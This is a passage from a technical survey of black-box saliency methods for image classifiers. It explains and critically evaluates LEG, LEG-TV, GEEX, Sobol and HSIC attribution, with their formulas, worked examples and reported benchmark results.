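γ = Σ⁻¹ E[(f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀)) z],

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the noise. (The paper's definition has the noise with the opposite sign, but its closed form agrees with this one.)

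To estimate LEG, the explainer queries the model on n noisy copies of the image, multiplies each noise pattern by the change in score it caused, averages the results and multiplies the average by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the noise covariance. If the noise is independent in every cell with standard deviation σ, the last step is division by σ². The procedure resembles RISE with noise patterns in place of masks, but it also subtracts the intact image's score from each query's score. Without this subtraction, a large intact-image score would add noise to the map.

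LEG is closely related to SmoothGrad, a white-box method that Smilkov and colleagues introduced in 2017. SmoothGrad adds noise to many copies of an image, computes the gradient for each copy and averages the gradients. This reduces the speckle in ordinary gradient maps, which often comes from tiny, rapid fluctuations in the model's output. Luo and colleagues note that LEG behaves like SmoothGrad under independent Gaussian noise, and that the two are identical if the model is linear near the image. In fact, a standard result called Stein's lemma makes them identical for any Gaussian noise, as long as the model is reasonably smooth:

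Σ⁻¹ E[(f(x₀ + z) − f(x₀)) z] = E[∇f(x₀ + z)].

The left side needs only queries, and the right side is what SmoothGrad computes with backpropagation.

The size of the noise determines what the map measures. Suppose the formula for the four-region example, f = 0.1 + 0.4A + 0.4 max(B, C), also holds for brightness values between 0 and 1, and that one eye is slightly dimmer than the other, with B = 1 and C = 0.9. The exact gradient gives B all the credit for the eyes, because a small change in C doesn't affect the maximum. Noise sometimes makes C the brighter eye, and the LEG values are then:

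| Noise (σ) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (exact gradient) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0 |

When the noise is small, LEG misses redundant evidence, much as occlusion does. Luo and colleagues recommend a σ of about 0.02. With less noise, the predictions hardly change and the map is close to zero. With much more, the noisy copies no longer resemble the original image. Very small noise is also a problem when an API rounds its probabilities, because rounding can hide small changes in the predictions.

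### Why the plain estimate converges slowly

The estimate approaches the true LEG slowly as the number of queries grows. For a grid of p₁ × p₂ cells and n queries, Luo and colleagues give an error of order √(p₁p₂/n) divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Σ. This eigenvalue is the variance of the noise in the direction where the noise varies least.

The estimate converges slowly because every query changes every cell, so the other cells add noise to each cell's estimate. For a linear model and independent Gaussian noise, the typical error of the whole map after n queries on a p₁ × p₂ grid is √((p₁p₂ + 1)/n) relative to the map's magnitude. A 28 × 28 grid has 784 cells, so the error is 100% with 785 queries, 36% with 6,000 and 10% with 78,500.

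As with masks, changing one cell at a time or fitting a linear regression would recover a linear model's effects exactly from 785 queries. The plain LEG estimate can't do this because it uses the noise's average covariance, Σ, instead of the covariance of the patterns drawn. Covert and Lee's unbiased variant of KernelSHAP lost efficiency for the same reason.

Researchers had used related estimates before LEG. *Model Agnostic Contrastive Explanations for Structured Data* (2019) moves the input a small distance in several random directions, multiplies each direction by the resulting change in score and averages the products, which gives an unbiased estimate of the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. *Black-Box Anomaly Attribution* (2023) averages the slopes from changing one feature at a time at random points near the input. It also mentions fitting a local linear model, which it describes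 as problematic for algorithms that need many gradients, though a single saliency map needs only one gradient.

*Position* (2026), a paper on training neural networks without backpropagation, argues that structured random directions give less variable gradient estimates than independent Gaussian noise. For a linear model on a 28 × 28 grid, 784 orthogonal directions give the exact gradient, while 784 independent ones leave an error of about 100%.

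### Choosing the map with the smallest jumps

LEG-TV reduces the error by assuming that the important cells form a few connected areas. TV stands for total variation, the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring cells. A 28 × 28 grid has 1,512 pairs of horizontal or vertical neighbours. On a map with one bright block of 10 × 10 cells and a uniform background, only 40 of these pairs have different values, compared with nearly all of them on a speckled map.

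LEG-TV considers all maps that are consistent with the queries and chooses the one with the smallest total variation. It solves

minimise ‖Dg‖₁ subject to ‖(D⁺)ᵀ(v − Σg)‖_∞ ≤ L,

where

- D is the differencing matrix, which has one row per pair of neighbours, so Dg lists all the jumps in the map g;
- ‖Dg‖₁ is the sum of the absolute jumps;
- v is the average, over all queries, of the noise pattern times the change in score;
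- D⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of D, which converts a list of jumps back into a map;
- ‖ ‖_∞ is the largest absolute value in a list;
- L is the largest mismatch that the explainer tolerates.

With unlimited queries, v would equal Σγ for the true map γ. L allows for the difference that sampling error causes when there are fewer queries. Minimising the sum of the jumps instead of their number makes the problem a linear program, which standard software can solve quickly. The solution usually still has many jumps of exactly zero. Solving it on a 28 × 28 grid took less than three seconds on an ordinary 8-core computer.

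L controls how much the method smooths. If L is 0, the result is the plain LEG estimate plus a constant, and if L is large enough, the map is blank. Luo and colleagues found that the value in their theorem usually smoothed too much. They instead used 10% or 30% of the smallest L that produces a blank map, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't cover the settings in their experiments.

In earlier statistical work, *The Dantzig Selector*, Candes and Tao (2007) also looked for the simplest solution consistent with the data. They estimated many coefficients from few measurements by minimising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values under a similar constraint. They report that 5 or 6 random measurements per nonzero coefficient are generally enough. If jumps were as easy to recover, a map with 40 of them would need only 200 to 240 queries.

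In Candes and Tao's Dantzig selector, the constraint uses the measurements actually made, so the program can recover the coefficients exactly if they are sparse enough and the measurements have no noise. LEG-TV's constraint instead uses the average covariance Σ, like the plain estimate, so v differs from Σγ by chance even for a perfectly linear model. This error could increase the number of queries LEG-TV needs. Using the covariance of the noise patterns actually drawn would remove it without extra queries, but the LEG-TV paper includes no test of this.

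### What the theorem says about the number of queries

Let γ* be the true LEG map, γ̃ the LEG-TV estimate and s the number of nonzero jumps in γ*. The theorem sets L to √(2‖D⁺‖₁ log(p₁p₂/ε)/n), where ‖D⁺‖₁ is the largest sum of absolute values in any column of D⁺. With probability 1 − ε, the error is then at most

‖γ* − γ̃ − c‖ ≤ (1/κ) × (C_p/C_d) × √(s log(p₁p₂/ε)/n).

Here ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares, and c is a constant added to every cell, so it doesn't affect their ranking. C_p grows in proportion to (p₁p₂)^¼, and C_d is the smallest positive singular value of D. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of queries and grows with the square root of the number of jumps.

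The theorem also requires κ to be positive. This number, a restricted eigenvalue, is the smallest value of

Δᵀ(D⁺)ᵀΣD⁺Δ / ‖Δ‖²,

where Δ is a list of errors in the jumps. The minimum covers only errors that an actual map could have and that are at least as large in total on the s true jumps as on all the other pairs of neighbours. The condition rules out noise that never varies along one of these error patterns. No query would then reveal such an error.

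Luo and colleagues conclude that, ignoring logarithmic terms, a number of queries of order s × √(p₁p₂) is enough. For the 10 × 10 block on a 28 × 28 grid, s × √(p₁p₂) is 40 × 28 = 1,120. This number leaves out the constants, the desired accuracy and the logarithm, which alone is about 10 for ε = 0.05, so it isn't a recommended budget. It is more useful for comparison with the plain estimate, whose corresponding number is p₁p₂ = 784.

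By this measure, LEG-TV has the advantage only if the map has fewer than 28 jumps. A 7 × 7 block already has 28, unless it touches the edge of the grid. A finer grid doesn't help much. Splitting each cell into four doubles both the number of jumps for the same object and the width of the grid, so s × √(p₁p₂) quadruples, as does the number of cells.

The authors' reading also treats C_d as a constant, although it shrinks as the grid grows. On a square grid with m cells per side,

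C_d = 2 sin(π/(2m)) ≈ π/m.

For m = 28, this is about 0.112. Luo and colleagues' proof, in *Supplementary Materials for Statistically Consistent Saliency Estimation*, first bounds the error in the jumps, then converts it into an error in the map. Small errors in the jumps can add up across the grid. For example, a map that shifts gradually from slightly too bright on the left to too dark on the right has a tiny error in each jump but a large total error. On a 28 × 28 grid, the conversion can multiply the error by 1/0.112 ≈ 8.9.

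Making up for this factor takes 8.9² ≈ 80 times as many queries, or about 89,000 instead of 1,120. In general, if κ stays the same, the sufficient number of queries grows as s × (p₁p₂)^1.5 instead of s × (p₁p₂)^0.5. The printed theorem bounds the square of the error while the proof bounds the error itself, but the dependence on C_d is the same either way. The proof also seems to understate the sampling error, because it uses ‖D⁺‖₁ where McDiarmid's inequality, which limits how far an average can stray from its expected value, requires its square, ‖D⁺‖₁².

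These are upper bounds, so they don't show that LEG-TV needs that many queries. Penalising jumps may work well on real images, where errors rarely take the worst possible form. But the theorem doesn't show that LEG-TV needs fewer queries than the plain estimate, so the case for LEG-TV depends on experiments.

### Noise that pushes neighbouring cells apart

The bound is inversely proportional to κ, which depends on the noise. Luo and colleagues therefore designed noise that makes κ large. Its covariance is

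Σ = σ² (DᵀD + (1/(p₁p₂)) 11ᵀ),

where 11ᵀ is a matrix of ones. One way to generate it is to draw a random number for each pair of neighbours, add it to one cell and subtract it from the other. A small random shift in the brightness of the whole image supplies the second term. The noise tends to push neighbouring cells in opposite directions, and an example in the supplement looks like a checkerboard.

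This suits LEG-TV because the method has to find the jumps. If two neighbouring cells always became brighter together, the scores would show their combined effect but not how much each contributed. Changing their brightness in opposite directions shows the difference between their effects directly. With this noise, κ equals σ², which Luo and colleagues describe as the highest value possible without knowing where the jumps are.

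Part of the increase comes from stronger noise. On a 28 × 28 grid, the new noise has an average variance of about 3.9σ² per cell. Independent noise of the same strength has a κ of at least 0.48σ², so the new pattern improves the bound by a factor of at most 2.1, which would save at most about three quarters of the queries.

The LEG paper says independent noise is best for plain LEG. The new noise has very little variance in broad patterns, such as one side of the image becoming brighter than the other. On a 28 × 28 grid, the variance of the broadest pattern is about 1/600 that of the finest. Plain LEG divides by this small variance, which magnifies its errors, whereas LEG-TV fills in broad areas by assuming they are smooth.

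Luo and colleagues also caution that changing the noise changes the estimand. LEG averages the gradient over the noisy copies, which depend on the noise used. In the four-region example with one dimmer eye, suppose the eyes are neighbours on a 2 × 2 grid and the noise in each cell has a standard deviation of 0.1. Independent noise gives the eyes 0.304 and 0.096, while the new noise gives them 0.292 and 0.108. The difference is small here, but part of any speed-up may come from estimating an easier quantity. To measure the sampling error, one should therefore compare a LEG-TV map with one made with the same noise and many more queries.

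### Experiments with LEG and LEG-TV

The main experiment used VGG-19, a larger relative of VGG16, and 500 ImageNet photographs. Each black-box method had 6,000 queries per image. LEG, LEG-TV and C-Shapley scored patches of 8 × 8 pixels, while LIME and KernelSHAP scored superpixels. Luo and colleagues then masked each image in order of saliency and recorded the smallest share they had to mask before VGG-19's top class changed. Lower is better:

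| Method | Shifted by 100 | Black | Mean colour | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEG | 0.163 | 0.062 | 0.118 | 0.069 |
| LEG-TV | 0.170 | 0.056 | 0.116 | 0.068 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.251 | 0.059 | 0.074 | 0.060 |
| LIME | 0.269 | 0.111 | 0.161 | 0.084 |
| C-Shapley | 0.380 | 0.101 | 0.131 | 0.105 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.318 | 0.086 | 0.115 | 0.089 |

The standard errors are between 0.003 and 0.018. The table doesn't support the paper's conclusion that LEG and LEG-TV consistently outperform the other methods. Both clearly beat KernelSHAP in the first column, by 0.163 to 0.251, but KernelSHAP clearly beats both with the mean colour, by 0.074 to 0.118. With black, the differences between the three are too small to rank them, and with random noise KernelSHAP is slightly ahead.

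The first column also favours gradient methods. That test darkens each pixel by 100 steps (on a scale of 0 to 255) if its saliency is positive and lightens it by the same amount if its saliency is negative. The sign of a gradient shows which of these changes should lower the score, whereas the sign of a LIME or KernelSHAP value shows whether the region supports the prediction when it is visible.

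LEG and LEG-TV are practically tied in every column, so the experiment gives no evidence that penalising jumps improves the ranking. The large budget may explain this, since a penalty is most useful when there are fewer queries than unknowns, and here there were 6,000 queries for 784 patches. In a linear model, plain LEG would have an error of about 36% at that budget, or 63% if the three colour channels shared the queries. Each method ran with only one budget, so the comparison can't show whether LEG-TV needs fewer queries than plain LEG to reach a given quality. It also didn't include occlusion or RISE.

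The supplement fills neither gap. It adds a test on 100 handwritten MNIST digits of 28 × 28 pixels, in which LEG and LEG-TV did best with three of four ways of masking. LEG-TV used 20,000 queries per digit, about 25 times as many as hiding each pixel once. Even the example maps of ImageNet photographs in the main paper took 10,000 queries per colour channel, or 30,000 per image.

Luo and colleagues also tested whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They replaced VGG-19's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from the last layer backwards, and recomputed the maps for 30 photographs. The LEG-TV maps began to lose their patterns after one or two steps and ended up blank or random. Plain LEG also passed the test, so the smoothing doesn't explain the result. Some white-box methods fail this test, but it is easier for LEG because LEG uses only the network's outputs,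 which contain little information about the object once the weights are random.

### Likelihood-ratio gradients and noise in blocks

*Forward Learning for Gradient-based Black-box Saliency Map Generation* reaches almost the same formula from a different direction. The likelihood-ratio method multiplies the score of each noisy copy by the negative gradient of the logarithm of the noise's probability density. For independent Gaussian noise, the estimate is

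(1/(nσ²)) Σᵢ f(x₀ + zᵢ) zᵢ,

where Σᵢ means a sum over the n copies. The paper proves that its expected value is the average gradient over the noisy copies, so the estimand is again SmoothGrad's.

The only difference from plain LEG is that the formula doesn't subtract f(x₀). This leaves the expected value unchanged but can add a lot of sampling error, like the constant in RISE. In a linear model, the variance of each cell's estimate is

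(f(x₀)²/σ² + ‖g‖² + gᵢ²)/n,

where g is the gradient. Subtracting f(x₀) removes the first term. If the intact image scores 0.9 and the noise typically changes the score by 0.1, that term is 81 times as large as ‖g‖², so leaving it in means about 82 times as many queries. The published algorithm mostly avoids the problem by using the cross-entropy loss, −log p, instead of the probability p. At p = 0.9 the loss is only 0.105, and the same calculation gives about twice as many queries. Subtracting the intact image's loss would save these too, at the cost of one query.

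The paper reports the cosine similarity between the estimated gradient and the exact one. For comparison, the bottom row of this table gives the similarity one would expect for a linear model with 224 × 224 × 3 inputs if the explainer subtracts f(x₀):

| Noisy copies | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 2.6% | 3.1% | 7.8% | 11.4% | 20.5% |
| Linear model | 0.8% | 2.6% | 8.1% | 25.0% | 63.2% |

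The large number of inputs is enough to explain the low similarity up to 1,000 copies. With more copies, the measured similarity is far lower than the number of inputs would predict. A likely reason is the strong noise, which has a variance of 1.0 in the main experiments. The estimate converges to the gradient averaged over very noisy images. This average may differ considerably from the gradient at the original image, and more queries don't remove that difference.

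Adding noise only inside a random rectangular block of the image is meant to reduce the variance. The similarity rose to 14.8% with blocks covering half of the image and to 38.5% with blocks covering a tenth.

The proof that blocks reduce the variance assumes that each pixel receives noise as often as it would without blocks. With blocks covering a tenth of the image, this takes ten times as many queries. For the same total number of queries, the advantage disappears in a linear model, because the rest of the image disturbs each pixel's estimate only a tenth as much, but the pixel also receives noise only a tenth as often. The paper doesn't give the number of queries for each block size, so the higher similarity may come from extra queries. It may also come from leaving most of the image intact, which would bring the estimand closer to the exact gradient.

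In a test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, the researchers used the estimated gradients in several white-box methods. These are some of the deletion and insertion scores, in percent:

| Method | ResNet-18 deletion | ResNet-18 insertion | ViT-B deletion | ViT-B insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 13.3 | 60.3 | 16.5 | 67.3 |
| Gradient, exact | 15.7 | 58.2 | 18.3 | 65.2 |
| Gradient, estimated | 15.4 | 58.7 | 18.0 | 65.6 |
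| Integrated Gradients, exact | 11.9 | 62.2 | 15.1 | 70.0 |
| Integrated Gradients, estimated | 10.3 | 64.8 | 14.3 | 72.5 |

RISE beat the plain estimated gradient on both networks but lost to the estimated version of Integrated Gradients. That version needs a gradient at each of 50 steps, which would take 50,000 queries at 1,000 noisy copies per gradient. RISE used 8,000, so the table doesn't show a saving in queries.

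The estimated gradients also scored better than the exact ones throughout. The researchers suggest that the noise smooths the gradients and makes them more robust. If so, a good deletion score is weak evidence that the estimate is accurate.

The same paper shows how to get a target score from a model that returns only text. The explainer can prompt GPT-Vision, an OpenAI model that accepts images, to name the image's category, and score the answer by its distance from the target category in WordNet, a database of related words. For longer answers, an open model can turn the answer and a reference text into lists of numbers, whose cosine similarity becomes the score. In one demonstration, GPT-Vision was wrong about which of two cars was slower, and the map highlighted mainly the left car. The researchers infer that the model couldn't determine speed from the image, but the map alone doesn't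 establish this.

### Adding up gradients along a path

A model can rely on a region and still have almost no gradient there, as in Sarpong and Commey's example, f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Averaging the slope at x = 1 over noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 raises it only from 0.034 to about 0.10. Integrated Gradients adds up the slopes between 0 and 1 to get the full effect of x, 0.993.

*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) does the same with queries alone. Its method, GEEX, picks a random point on the straight line between a reference image and the real one, adds noise and queries the model. It then multiplies the score by the noise, averages over all queries and multiplies each pixel's result by the difference between its real and reference values. Each query uses a different point on the line, so GEEX doesn't need a separate set of noisy copies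 for each step, and 5,000 queries cover the whole path. It also queries the model with both each noise pattern and its opposite, which cancels the constant part of the score.

With enough queries, the GEEX scores add up to the difference between the smoothed model's scores for the real and reference images. The smoothed model's score is an average over the noise, so strong noise can change the total.

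Cai and Wunder compared GEEX with RISE and LIME at 5,000 queries each. On ImageNet they explained Inception V3, which takes images of 299 × 299 pixels. They deleted pixels in order of saliency and measured the average share of the original score that was lost, so higher is better:

| Method | Access | Blurred replacement | Noise replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | white-box | 0.881 | 0.916 |
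| GEEX | black-box | 0.795 | 0.906 |
| RISE | black-box | 0.766 | 0.870 |
| LIME | black-box | 0.693 | 0.884 |
| SmoothGrad | white-box | 0.378 | 0.856 |
| Estimated gradient, no path | black-box | 0.381 | 0.729 |
| Random order | none | 0.400 | 0.743 |

GEEX beat the other black-box methods in both columns and in all four tests on smaller greyscale images. The blurred column may favour it slightly, because GEEX used the same blurred image as its reference. A chart in the paper shows GEEX's score approaching that of Integrated Gradients as the number of queries grows.

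The estimated gradient without a path was slightly worse than random deletion in both columns. SmoothGrad, which averages exact gradients, also did worse than random with the blurred replacement, so sampling error can't fully explain this. That is a concern for LEG, which estimates the same quantity under Gaussian noise. LEG's better results on VGG-19 came from coarser patches and other ways of masking.

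On large images, GEEX blurs its noise so that neighbouring pixels change together, the opposite of Luo and colleagues' choice. Blurred noise is more likely to erase local patterns, so it changes the score more. But GEEX's formula assumes independent noise, and Cai and Wunder acknowledge that blurring makes the estimate less correct but more useful. LEG's formula corrects for correlated noise by multiplying by Σ⁻¹, without which the estimate is a blurred version of the gradient.

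*Derivative-Free Diffusion Manifold-Constrained Gradient for Unified XAI* (Kim et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to restrict the estimated gradient to changes that keep the image natural. The method produces both saliency maps and counterfactuals, which are altered images that receive a different prediction.

*GEFA* (Cai, Ardoin and Wunder, 2025), the successor to GEEX, estimates gradients in a proxy space instead of pixel space, so it also works for text and tabular data. The paper shows that the method gives unbiased estimates of Shapley values.

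Gradients along a path can produce Shapley values, as masking shows. Suppose each region is visible with probability p. A region's gradient is the rate at which the mean score changes as that region's probability rises. The likelihood-ratio formula for this gradient is the same as Hatakeyama and colleagues' correction of RISE. In the four-region example, the gradient is 0.4 for A, 0.4 × (1 − p) for B and C, and 0 for D. Averaging over all values of p from 0 to 1 gives 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0, which are the Shapley values.

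Cai and colleagues report that their method produces better explanations than traditional sampling estimators of Shapley values, which they say waste information by computing each region's contribution separately. Paired KernelSHAP and Leverage SHAP also avoid this waste because they use every query to estimate every region's contribution, so they are stronger baselines when queries are limited.

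## Measuring variance and dependence: Sobol and HSIC attribution

RISE and LEG average a region's effect over many altered images, so positive effects in some images can cancel out negative effects in others. Sobol attribution, which Fel and colleagues introduced in 2021, instead measures how much each region makes the score vary, in either direction. HSIC attribution, which an overlapping team introduced in 2022, measures how strongly the score depends on whether a region is visible. Both are meant to produce a better map than RISE with fewer queries.

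### Splitting the variance of the score

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, come from sensitivity analysis. Engineers and physicists use them to find out which inputs of a simulation affect its output most. Here the inputs are the mask values. If the explainer shows or hides each region independently at random, the target score has some variance V, which splits exactly into a part for each region, a part for each pair, and so on:

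V = Σᵢ Vᵢ + Σᵢⱼ Vᵢⱼ + …

Vᵢ is the variance of E[f | zᵢ], the mean score given the state of region i. Vᵢⱼ is what regions i and j contribute together beyond their separate parts. Two indices follow from this split:

- The first-order index, Sᵢ = Vᵢ/V, is region i's own share of the variance.
- The total index, Tᵢ, adds every interaction that involves region i. It equals E[Var(f | all other regions)]/V, the share of the variance that remains, on average, when all the other regions stay fixed.

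In the four-region example, suppose each region is visible with probability ½. The variance of the score is then 0.07. The mean score is 0.8 when A is visible and 0.4 when it is hidden, and two equally likely values 0.4 apart have a variance of 0.4²/4 = 0.04. For B and C, the means are 0.7 and 0.5, which gives 0.01 each. These add up to 0.06, and the remaining 0.01 comes from the interaction between the eyes.

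| Region | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| A (mouth) | 0.571 | 0.571 |
| B (one eye) | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| C (other eye) | 0.143 | 0.286 |
| D | 0 | 0 |

The total indices add up to more than 1 because the interaction counts towards both eyes.

The first-order index adds little to the corrected RISE score. With these masks, Vᵢ is a quarter of the square of that score, so the two rank regions in the same order unless some scores are negative. The total index can differ much more. For example, suppose a model returns 0.9 when both eyes are visible or both are hidden, and 0.1 when only one is visible. Showing an eye raises the model's output half of the time and lowers it the other half, so the eye's corrected RISE score and first-order index are both 0, but its total index is 1.

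Fel and colleagues use image masks with values anywhere between 0 and 1, which dim a region instead of hiding it, and this changes the quantity being estimated. If the face detector's formula also held for brightness, and all brightness values were equally likely, the total index would be 0.60 for the mouth and 0.24 for each eye.

### Redrawing one region at a time

Sobol attribution estimates the total indices with a formula by the statistician Michiel Jansen:

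1. Draw N random masks, a₁ to a_N, and a second set of N masks.
2. Query the model on each mask in the first set, and compute the variance of the scores, V̂.
3. For each region i, copy every mask in the first set, but take the value for region i from the second set. Query the model on these copies, c₁ⁱ to c_Nⁱ.
4. Compute T̂ᵢ = (1/(2N)) Σⱼ (f(aⱼ) − f(cⱼⁱ))² / V̂.

This resembles running occlusion on N partly hidden images instead of on the intact one. For example, if the face detector scores 0.9 when a mask shows only A and B, and redrawing B as hidden lowers the score to 0.5, then 0.4² = 0.16 is added to B's sum. If C had also been visible, the contribution would have been 0.

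The first set takes N queries and the copies take N × d. Querying the second set as well brings the total to N(d + 2), which is 32 × 123 = 3,936 queries for N = 32 and an 11 × 11 grid. The second set's scores are used only for first-order indices, so a user who wants only total indices can skip those 32 queries. The saving can be larger for text, where the masks are binary. Redrawing a word's value then leaves it unchanged about half of the time, and the explainer can reuse the earlier score.

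Each copy gives information about only one region, which wastes queries compared with RISE or a regression. But the other regions add much less noise, because they are the same in both queries. Region D's estimate is exactly 0 with any number of masks, whereas RISE adds random speckle to the background.

The first-order estimate lacks this advantage, because it compares masks that have only region i in common. With 32 random binary masks in the first set, an eye's first-order index exceeds the background's by 0.143 on average, with a standard error of about 0.17. For the total index, the margin is 0.286 and the standard error about 0.09.

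### Evenly spread masks

Independent random masks cover the range of possible values unevenly. Among 32 masks, a region that is visible with probability ½ appears in 16 on average, but 13 or 19 would not be unusual. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods choose points that are spread more evenly. Fel and colleagues use a Sobol sequence, a fixed list of points in which every region takes high and low values about equally often.

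Covering regions evenly also helps simpler methods. If every region appears in exactly half of the masks, RISE's constant adds the same amount to each region's total and doesn't affect the ranking. But 32 masks cannot evenly cover the combinations of 121 regions, and the theoretical advantage of quasi-Monte Carlo also requires the model's score to vary smoothly.

In the doctoral thesis *Sparks of Explainability*, which includes the Sobol work, Fel (2024) credits these sequences with halving the computation time. The published comparisons do not isolate their effect, because Sobol attribution also differs from RISE in its formula, grid and range of mask values. The halving reflects a choice of 3,936 queries for Sobol and 8,000 for RISE.

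### Results for Sobol attribution

Fel and colleagues report these deletion scores for the same 2,000 photographs on which they tested occlusion:

| Method | Queries | ResNet50V2 | VGG16 | EfficientNet | MobileNetV2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sobol, total index | 3,936 | 0.121 | 0.109 | 0.104 | 0.107 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.127 | 0.121 | 0.119 | 0.114 |
| Sobol, signed | 4,058 | 0.145 | 0.114 | 0.147 | 0.141 |
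| Sobol, first-order index | 3,936 | 0.170 | 0.147 | 0.129 | 0.143 |
| Random order | – | 0.235 | 0.168 | 0.124 | 0.137 |

The total index beat RISE on all four networks with half as many queries. It also won all four comparisons in the pointing game, by 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

On insertion, which is reported only in the paper's appendix, RISE instead scored higher on every network by 0.11 to 0.18, for instance with 0.546 against 0.370 on ResNet50V2. Fel and colleagues consider insertion less relevant because it starts from an empty image, far from the one being explained, and because the first few pixels strongly influence the result. That is a reasonable argument for giving deletion more weight, but the losses on insertion are on average about 15 times as large as the gains on deletion.

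They also varied the budget on ResNet50V2:

| Queries | 492 | 984 | 1,476 | 1,968 | 2,460 | 3,936 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion score | 0.151 | 0.140 | 0.132 | 0.123 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

So about 2,000 queries are enough on an 11 × 11 grid. The paper calls the score at 492 queries competitive, but it is clearly worse than RISE's 0.127. The budget test did not include RISE with fewer than 8,000 queries.

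The first-order index performed poorly, and on EfficientNet and MobileNetV2 it did worse than a random order. Fel and colleagues concluded from these results that modelling interactions is critical, but noise is at least as likely an explanation, because the first-order estimate is so imprecise with 32 masks.

Squaring the changes in score removes their direction, so a region that lowers the score can rank as high as one that raises it. A signed version of the method gives each total Sobol index the sign of the region's occlusion score, which takes another 122 queries. It improved the pointing game score in three of four comparisons but made every deletion score worse. Fel and colleagues recommend it for photographs that contain several kinds of object, because hiding an object of another class can also change the score a lot.

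Taking the sign from occlusion brings back occlusion's weakness with redundant regions. In the face detector, each eye gets a sign of 0, so its signed index is 0 instead of 0.286. In a real network, a tiny rise in the score when an important but redundant region is occluded would send that region to the bottom of the ranking. It might be better to take the sign from the masks already queried, by checking whether the score usually rises when the region becomes more visible. In the face detector, this gives both eyes a positive sign without extra queries.

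### HSIC: comparing the scores with and without a region

If a region doesn't affect the model's score, the scores have the same distribution whether the masks show it or hide it. The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how different the distributions are when the region is shown and when it is hidden. *Making Sense of Dependence* (Novello, Fel and Vigouroux, 2022) introduced a saliency method based on HSIC.

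HSIC works by comparing pairs of masks. If two masks that agree about a region (both show it or both hide it) also tend to get similar scores, the score depends on that region. For n masks with scores y₁ to y_n, the estimate is

HSICᵢ = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²,

where

- K is an n × n table with a 1 for each pair of masks that agree about region i and a 0 for each pair that disagrees;
- L is a table of how similar the scores of each pair are, exp(−(yⱼ − yₖ)²/(2σ²)), with σ set to the median score;
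- H is a matrix that subtracts the mean from every row and column;
- tr is the trace, which here adds up the products of matching entries in the two centred tables.

One set of n queries is enough for all regions, because each mask either shows or hides each region. L stays the same, and only K changes from one region to the next. The table calculations take little time compared with the queries. Novello and colleagues also use Latin hypercube sampling to spread the masks evenly, which makes each region visible in exactly half of them.

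**A squared covariance.** The formula becomes much simpler if L uses the product yⱼyₖ, known as a linear kernel, as its measure of similarity. Let sⱼ be 1 if mask j shows the region and −1 if it hides it. Each entry of K is then (1 + sⱼsₖ)/2, and centring removes the constant. What remains is

HSICᵢ = ½ × [Σⱼ (sⱼ − s̄)(yⱼ − ȳ) / (n − 1)]² = ½ × cov(s, y)²,

where s̄ and ȳ are means. In terms of the usual mask values of 0 and 1, this is 2 × cov(z, y)². For the four-region example, it gives 0.02 for A, 0.005 each for B and C, and 0 for D.

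Part of HSIC's advantage over RISE comes from centring, because a covariance subtracts the mean score. In the face detector, centring cut the number of queries from 328 to 40. Subtracting the mean from a set of RISE scores gives the same gain without HSIC.

The exponential similarity that Novello and colleagues use can also detect a region that changes the spread of the scores without changing their mean. It makes little difference in the face detector, where A's value is about 4.5 times that of an eye, compared with 4 times for the linear version.

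The linear version is also exactly half of Vᵢ, the numerator of the first-order Sobol index. HSIC attribution needs fewer model queries than Sobol attribution, largely because it doesn't measure a region's total effect. For the model that responds to whether the eyes match, HSIC assigns each eye an attribution of 0 even with the exponential similarity, because the distribution of the model's scores is the same with and without that eye.

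This limitation may rarely matter for ordinary photographs. Novello and colleagues also tried a total version of HSIC that includes interactions and found no significant benefit. HSIC's good deletion scores are further evidence that noise, not the lack of interactions, spoiled the first-order Sobol maps.

HSIC can also score two regions jointly. Subtracting their separate scores from the joint score gives their interaction, provided the similarity table for the masks has a suitable form. Novello and colleagues derive such a form for binary masks. In the linear version, the interaction score is 0.0025 for the two eyes and 0 for every other pair. In a photograph of a puma, the interaction between the left and right whiskers scored 9.2, while the most important single patch, around the eye and forehead, scored 8.2.

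These scores need no extra queries, but a 7 × 7 grid has 1,176 pairs of cells. Even if no pair interacted, the largest estimated interaction would typically be about 3.4 standard errors from zero. Novello and colleagues chose their examples by hand because many images showed no strong interactions. Users should check a striking pair by hiding the two regions separately and together on several partly masked copies of the image.

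### How much cheaper HSIC is than Sobol attribution

According to Novello and colleagues, HSIC needs n queries to reach an error of order 1/√n, while Sobol attribution needs n(d + 2). On a 7 × 7 grid (d = 49), this suggests a 51-fold saving, but the comparison leaves out the constants. HSIC's constant grows with the number of regions that affect the score, because each of them adds noise to every region's estimate.

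If all 49 regions contribute equally and do not interact, HSIC with the linear kernel needs about 4,800 queries with independent random masks to estimate the size of each effect to within about 10%. Sobol attribution with binary masks needs about 25 masks in its first set, or 1,275 queries. If only 5 of the 49 regions matter, HSIC needs about 400 queries, while Sobol attribution still needs 1,275. HSIC therefore needs fewer queries when the evidence is concentrated in a few regions, as it often is in photographs of a single object.

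### Results for HSIC attribution

Novello and colleagues tested HSIC on 1,000 ImageNet photographs with a 7 × 7 grid and two budgets:

| Method | Queries | ResNet50 deletion | ResNet50 insertion | EfficientNet deletion | EfficientNet insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HSIC | 764 | 0.106 | 0.470 | 0.095 | 0.357 |
| HSIC | 1,536 | 0.105 | 0.481 | 0.094 | 0.366 |
| RISE | 8,000 | 0.114 | 0.554 | 0.113 | 0.439 |
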